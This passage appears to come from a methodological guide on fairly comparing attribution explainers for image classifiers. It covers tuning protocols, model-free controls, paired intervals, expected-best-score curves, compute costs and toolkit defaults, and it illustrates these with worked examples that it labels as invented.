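Møller and colleagues report no planted-feature test for Ra-NEM. Schinagl and colleagues ran a small one for AHA. They fine-tuned a transformer on ImageNet after adding a white circle to every training image of sunglasses, and the new classifier recognised all the sunglasses images that had the circle. AHA had been trained on the original classifier. Its maps at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses, then shifted towards the circle over five refinement steps. The paper shows only example images, with no score or comparison with other explainers. A fuller test would retrain AHA and Ra-NEM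 on the altered classifier and count how often each explainer, including LIME and RISE, ranks the circle first.

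## A procedure for a fair comparison

In a fair comparison, researchers search equally thoroughly for good settings for every explainer, then score the chosen settings on inputs they did not use in the search. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that the field has no standard evaluation protocol, so researchers must write their own. The steps below assume images, but they also work for sentences or the rows of a table.

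### The steps and the reasons for them

1. State the question. "Which explainer should people run if they won't tune it?" calls for default settings, while "Which explainer can give the best maps for this classifier?" calls for tuned ones. The question also determines what "missing" should mean, and therefore which replacement rule fits.
2. Fix the metric settings in advance. Write down the model output to track, the replacement rule, the removal order, the step size, the treatment of ties and the way to summarise the curve. Anyone who decides these after seeing the results can pick the winner. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that even the summary is a choice, because some papers use the area under the curve and others correlate the model's outputs with the attribution scores. If several settings suit the question equally well, list them all and average the ranks, as the Mean Resilience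 Rank does.
3. Separate tuning images from reporting images. Split them at random, but keep scans of the same patient or frames of the same video together, since near-copies in both sets would hide selection bias. An explainer that needs training, such as Ra-NEM, also needs a third set.
4. Write down each explainer's search space and budget. Give the range of every setting, the search method and the number of tries, and include the default setting among the tries.
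5. Tune all explainers or none. Otherwise, the comparison partly measures who received more attention.
6. Score the chosen settings on the reporting images, with the original replacement rule and at least one rule that played no part in tuning. New images expose selection bias, and a new rule exposes settings that only suit the old one. If the results prompt another round of tuning, that round needs new reporting images.
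7. Include a random ranking, a centre-weighted map and an edge detector as controls. They show how high a map can score without any information about the model.
8. Calculate intervals from paired differences, image by image, so that readers can tell a real lead from noise.
9. Publish every configuration tried, with its random seed and its score. Other researchers can then check the budget and work out what a smaller one would have achieved.

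Few papers publish this much. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried and 8% gave the ranges searched.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item reporting checklist for explainer studies, which they don't present as an agreed standard. The items include the model output being explained, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the number of samples, the random seeds, and at least one metric each for faithfulness and stability. The checklist leaves out how many configurations the researcher tried, over what ranges, and on which images. The checklist in *Show Your Work* covers the ranges and the number of configurations, so the two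 work best together.

### Controls that ignore the model

The random ranking uses a new random order for every image. Its insertion score minus its deletion score should average about zero if both tests use the same fill.

The centre-weighted map scores each pixel by its closeness to the middle of the image. Photographers tend to put the subject there, so this map often removes the object early in a deletion test. Its score also benefits, as with other smooth maps, from removing one compact region. The edge detector scores each pixel by how sharply the brightness changes around it. Comparing an explainer with this baseline shows whether the explainer does better than tracing outlines.

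None of these maps uses the classifier, so their scores come entirely from the photographs and the metric. If an explainer scores no better than the centre-weighted map, its score is no evidence that its attributions reflect the model's behaviour. The attributions could still be correct, since the classifier may rely on the middle of the image. Photographs with off-centre subjects are better for telling these two cases apart.

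Selbæk and Hammer used a similar control for tabular data. To check that good scores didn't come from the averaging that turns attributions into curves, they applied the same averaging to the model's own predictions, without using an explanation method. Every explanation method scored better than this baseline.

### Intervals from paired differences

With $N$ reporting images, a mean difference $\bar\delta$ between two explainers' scores and a standard deviation of the differences $s_\delta$, an approximate 95% interval is

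$$\bar\delta \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_\delta}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Suppose two explainers' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.25 across 1,000 images, but the per-image differences between them have a standard deviation of only 0.10. The paired comparison has a margin of error of 0.006. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give a margin of 0.022 and could hide a real difference of 0.010.

As the number of explainers grows, more intervals will exclude zero by chance. Five explainers form ten pairs, so if all five were equally good, an average of 0.5 of the ten 95% intervals in each study would wrongly show a difference. Naming the main comparison in advance avoids most of this problem. The intervals also cover only the variation between images, so an explainer that uses random samples or needs training should run several times with different seeds.

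### Plotting score against budget

Dodge and colleagues' 2019 paper shows how to estimate the expected best score at each budget from the scores that the researcher already has. If a random search has produced $N$ scores, sorted upwards as $v_1$ to $v_N$, the expected best of $n$ draws with replacement is

$$E_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

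The term $(i/N)^n$ is the chance that all $n$ draws come from the lowest $i$ scores. Subtracting the chance that they all come from the lowest $i-1$ leaves the chance that $v_i$ is the best score drawn.

Take five invented tuning scores: 0.42, 0.47, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.58. For $n = 2$, the brackets are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, which gives

$$0.04(0.42) + 0.12(0.47) + 0.20(0.50) + 0.28(0.53) + 0.36(0.58) = 0.530.$$

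These scores come from the tuning images, so the curve includes selection bias. To remove it, keep the brackets but replace each $v_i$ with the same setting's score on the reporting images. The tuning scores still decide which setting wins, and the reporting scores show how good that choice is. If the reporting scores of the five settings are 0.44, 0.47, 0.51, 0.54 and 0.53, in the same order, the two curves are:

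| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score on tuning images | 0.500 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 0.555 | 0.561 |
| Expected score of the chosen setting on reporting images | 0.498 | 0.518 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.531 |

Going from one try to five appears to gain 0.061, but only 0.033 of that remains on new images.

The upper curve ends at 0.561, although the best of the five scores is 0.58, because five draws with replacement miss the top score about a third of the time. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that the formula is too low on average for any $n$ above 1. Their alternative draws without replacement:

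$$U_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} v_i\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

For the five tuning scores, it gives 0.538 for two tries and 0.580 for five.

Removing the bias makes the estimate more variable. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, simulated searches of 30 tries and found that the original formula had the smaller mean squared error. In searches of 15 to 30 tries for two text classifiers, the unbiased formula also picked the worse classifier more often. But they made that comparison at $n = N$, where the unbiased formula returns the best score found. The result is a good reason not to compare two best scores directly, but it doesn't settle which formula is better for budgets well below $N$. Trying many more settings than the largest budget of interest is safest, because the two formulas then nearly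 agree.

The curve also needs a measure of uncertainty. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores, is a common method but works poorly for a maximum. In Tang and colleagues' simulations with 50 tries, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time for $n = 20$. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) derives confidence bands that cover the whole curve at the stated rate, even for small samples, and provides a library, opda, to compute them.

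All these methods assume independent random tries. They don't apply to an evolutionary search like the one in EVO-LRP, where each new candidate depends on earlier scores. For a complete grid, $E_n$ describes a random search over the points in that grid.

### What the search costs

Suppose a researcher tries 50 settings of an explainer on 500 tuning images and computes an insertion and a deletion curve for each map. A curve with 50 steps needs 51 model runs, including the starting point. The evaluation therefore takes

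$$50 \times 500 \times 2 \times 51 = 2{,}550{,}000$$

model runs per explainer. Producing the maps costs extra. For gradient saliency, each of the 25,000 maps adds the equivalent of only a few runs. If each RISE map needs 4,000 masks, the maps add

$$50 \times 500 \times 4{,}000 = 100{,}000{,}000$$

runs, about 40 times as many as the evaluation itself. Equal tries are therefore far from equal computation.

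Running times differ just as much. On one graphics card, Møller and colleagues needed an average of 12.8 seconds for a RISE map and 0.008 seconds for a saliency map. At those speeds, 25,000 maps would take 89 hours with RISE and a little over three minutes with saliency.

Screening can reduce the amount of computation. The researcher could test all 50 settings on 50 images and only the best ten on the other 450. This takes 7,000 maps instead of 25,000, and 28 million mask runs instead of 100 million. The budget curve becomes noisier, though, because 40 of the settings are scored on only 50 images.

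Scoring only the chosen setting on the reporting images takes far fewer model runs than scoring all 50. With 1,000 reporting images and two replacement rules, the curves for the chosen setting take 204,000 runs per explainer. The lower row of the budget table requires scoring all 50 settings on those images, which takes 5.1 million runs for one rule, plus 200 million for the RISE masks. For RISE, most researchers will probably have to use fewer settings or fewer images.

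### Which budget to equalise

An equal number of tries is suitable for comparing how good the maps are that each explainer can produce within its stated ranges. For a practical decision, such as which explainer to choose when only one day of computing time is available, equal computation is more suitable.

Comparing explainers at an equal number of settings can give a different answer from comparing them at an equal number of model runs. Evaluating 50 settings of a gradient-based explainer on the 500 images takes 2.55 million runs, enough to test only one setting of RISE. Evaluating 50 settings of RISE takes 102.55 million runs, enough to test about 2,000 gradient-based settings, if there were that many worth trying.

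The unit used to measure the search budget affects the comparison. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression with a convolutional network on text classification. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for up to ten tries, and the network was better with more. But one try took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the network on a graphics card. Logistic regression can make 25 tries in the time the network takes for one, so its early lead lasts longer when the budget is measured in time.

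Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule makes a comparison fair. Giving each method the same number of hyperparameter trials doesn't compensate for differences in their search spaces, and years of experience may already have narrowed the ranges searched for a popular method. Converting the number of trials to running time helps, but leaves out the effort of implementing each method.

Researchers usually use insertion and deletion curves to support claims about the quality of attribution maps, so the main comparison is better if every method gets the same number of hyperparameter tries. Each score should appear next to the amount of computation used to get it. The budget curve can also be plotted against model runs, in addition to tries, without new experiments.

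If the methods can't have equal tuning budgets, the rivals should get the larger one. Dodge and colleagues note that when a method with a small budget beats one with a large budget, tuning the winner more would not overturn the result. When the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both. Beating well-tuned rivals with default settings is therefore stronger evidence for a new explainer than winning after a long search. This holds only if there are enough tuning images, since a long search on a few images can leave the rivals with worse settings than they started with.

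### One comparison with three winners

The numbers in the next table are invented. Three explainers each get 50 random hyperparameter settings, with 500 images for tuning and 1,000 for reporting. Each score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. Both curves use blur as the fill, except in the last column, where both use the mean colour.

| Invented results | Default setting, reporting images | Best of 50, tuning images | Chosen setting, reporting images | Chosen setting, reporting images, mean colour |
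|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.440 | 0.455 | 0.452 | 0.305 |
| Explainer B | 0.400 | 0.490 | 0.470 | 0.328 |
| Explainer C | 0.410 | 0.484 | 0.480 | 0.331 |
| Centre-weighted map | – | – | 0.310 | 0.240 |
| Edge detector | – | – | 0.150 | 0.110 |
| Random ranking | – | – | 0.001 | −0.002 |

A has the best score at default settings, B has the best tuned score, and C has the best score when the chosen settings are tested on the reporting images, which were not used for tuning. B's score drops by 0.020 on these images, while A's drops by 0.003 and C's by 0.004. Harder images would probably have lowered all three scores by similar amounts, so most of B's extra drop looks like selection bias.

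Suppose every paired difference has a margin of error of 0.006. With blur, C leads B by 0.010, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.016. With the mean colour, C leads by 0.003, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.009, so the data don't show which is better in that case.

The table supports this conclusion: "After 50 random tries each, C scored 0.010 higher than B on new photographs for this classifier when blur replaced the removed pixels (95% interval 0.004 to 0.016). When the mean colour replaced them, we could not tell B and C apart. Without tuning, A scored highest." Calling C "the most faithful explainer" would claim too much. The longer wording specifies the tuning budget, model, data and fill, and it lets readers who won't tune anything see that they should choose A.

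The conclusion should also report the controls. The centre-weighted map reaches about two-thirds of C's score of 0.480 without using the classifier. C's lead of 0.170 over that map is therefore better evidence than its full score that C's attributions reflect the model.

### Software and its default settings

Four open-source toolkits cover most of this work. Captum produces attribution maps, Quantus evaluates them, and Xplique and OpenXAI do both. Wickstrøm and colleagues used Captum for the explainers in their manipulation study. Sarpong and Commey recommend Quantus for computing faithfulness and stability metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues count 27 metrics in the original Quantus paper and 11 in the original OpenXAI paper.

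| Toolkit | What it provides | Defaults to check |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | Explainers for models written in PyTorch | Starting input or fill, number of samples or integration steps, noise level, grouping of pixels into segments, whether scores keep their sign |
| Quantus | Evaluation metrics, including pixel flipping | Fill, features per step, removal order, normalisation, use of absolute values, logit or probability, whether the result is a curve or an area |
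| Xplique | Explainers and metrics, including insertion and deletion, mainly for TensorFlow | The explainer settings listed for Captum, plus the metric's fill, number of steps and share of pixels removed |
| OpenXAI | Data sets, trained models, explainers and metrics for tabular data | Number of top features tested, type and size of the changes to the input, explainer settings |

Defaults can change between versions, so it is safer to set every value explicitly and publish the version number. Anyone who combines toolkits should also check that neither discards the signs of the scores.

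Testing the software on a small model with known answers can reveal many of these choices. For ranking A in the four-feature example from the section on computing the curves, the deletion area should be 0.3125. A result of 0.36 means the software averages the curve's heights instead of using the trapezoidal rule, and 1.25 means it doesn't divide by the number of steps. A result of 0.6375 means it removes the least relevant features first.

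Wickstrøm and colleagues also propose an open database of benchmark results, built with tools such as Quantus and OpenXAI. If the database stored every configuration, not just the best ones, later researchers could plot budget curves without repeating the search.

### Judging a published comparison

Møller and colleagues' evaluation of Ra-NEM follows several of the steps. They kept training and reporting images separate, used paired tests, and added metrics that Ra-NEM doesn't directly optimise. (They name the test "rank-sum", which is for unpaired samples, so they presumably mean the signed-rank test.)

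The tuning is harder to judge because the Ra-NEM paper gives few of the rival methods' settings and reports no search over them. It does report results for different Ra-NEM settings. Increasing the number of subset sizes drawn per training image from one to eight raised Ra-NEM's ResNet50 score from 0.520 to 0.617. That gain of 0.097 is more than twice Ra-NEM's published lead over RISE on the same network, so a modest search over RISE's settings might have changed their ranking.

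The score for the published choice of six sizes, 0.607, is identical to the main result, which suggests that this study used the same images as the main result. Selection bias from it is probably small, because the paper kept six sizes although eight scored higher. The results support the claim that Ra-NEM scored best on average with the settings used, but not the claim that it would beat other methods if all were tuned equally.

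The same questions apply to any published comparison:

- What question does the comparison answer, and do the replacement rule and removal order suit it?
- Did the authors fix the metric settings in advance, or show that other reasonable settings give the same winner?
- Does the paper state the search ranges and the number of tries for every explainer, including the authors' own?
- Did the authors tune on one set of images and report on another?
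- Does the lead survive a replacement rule that neither tuning nor training used?
- Does the winner clearly beat a random ranking, a centre-weighted map and an edge detector?
- Are there intervals for the paired differences, and repeated runs for explainers that involve chance?
- Can readers get the code, the software versions and the score of every configuration?
- Does the conclusion name the model, the data, the replacement rule and the tuning budget?
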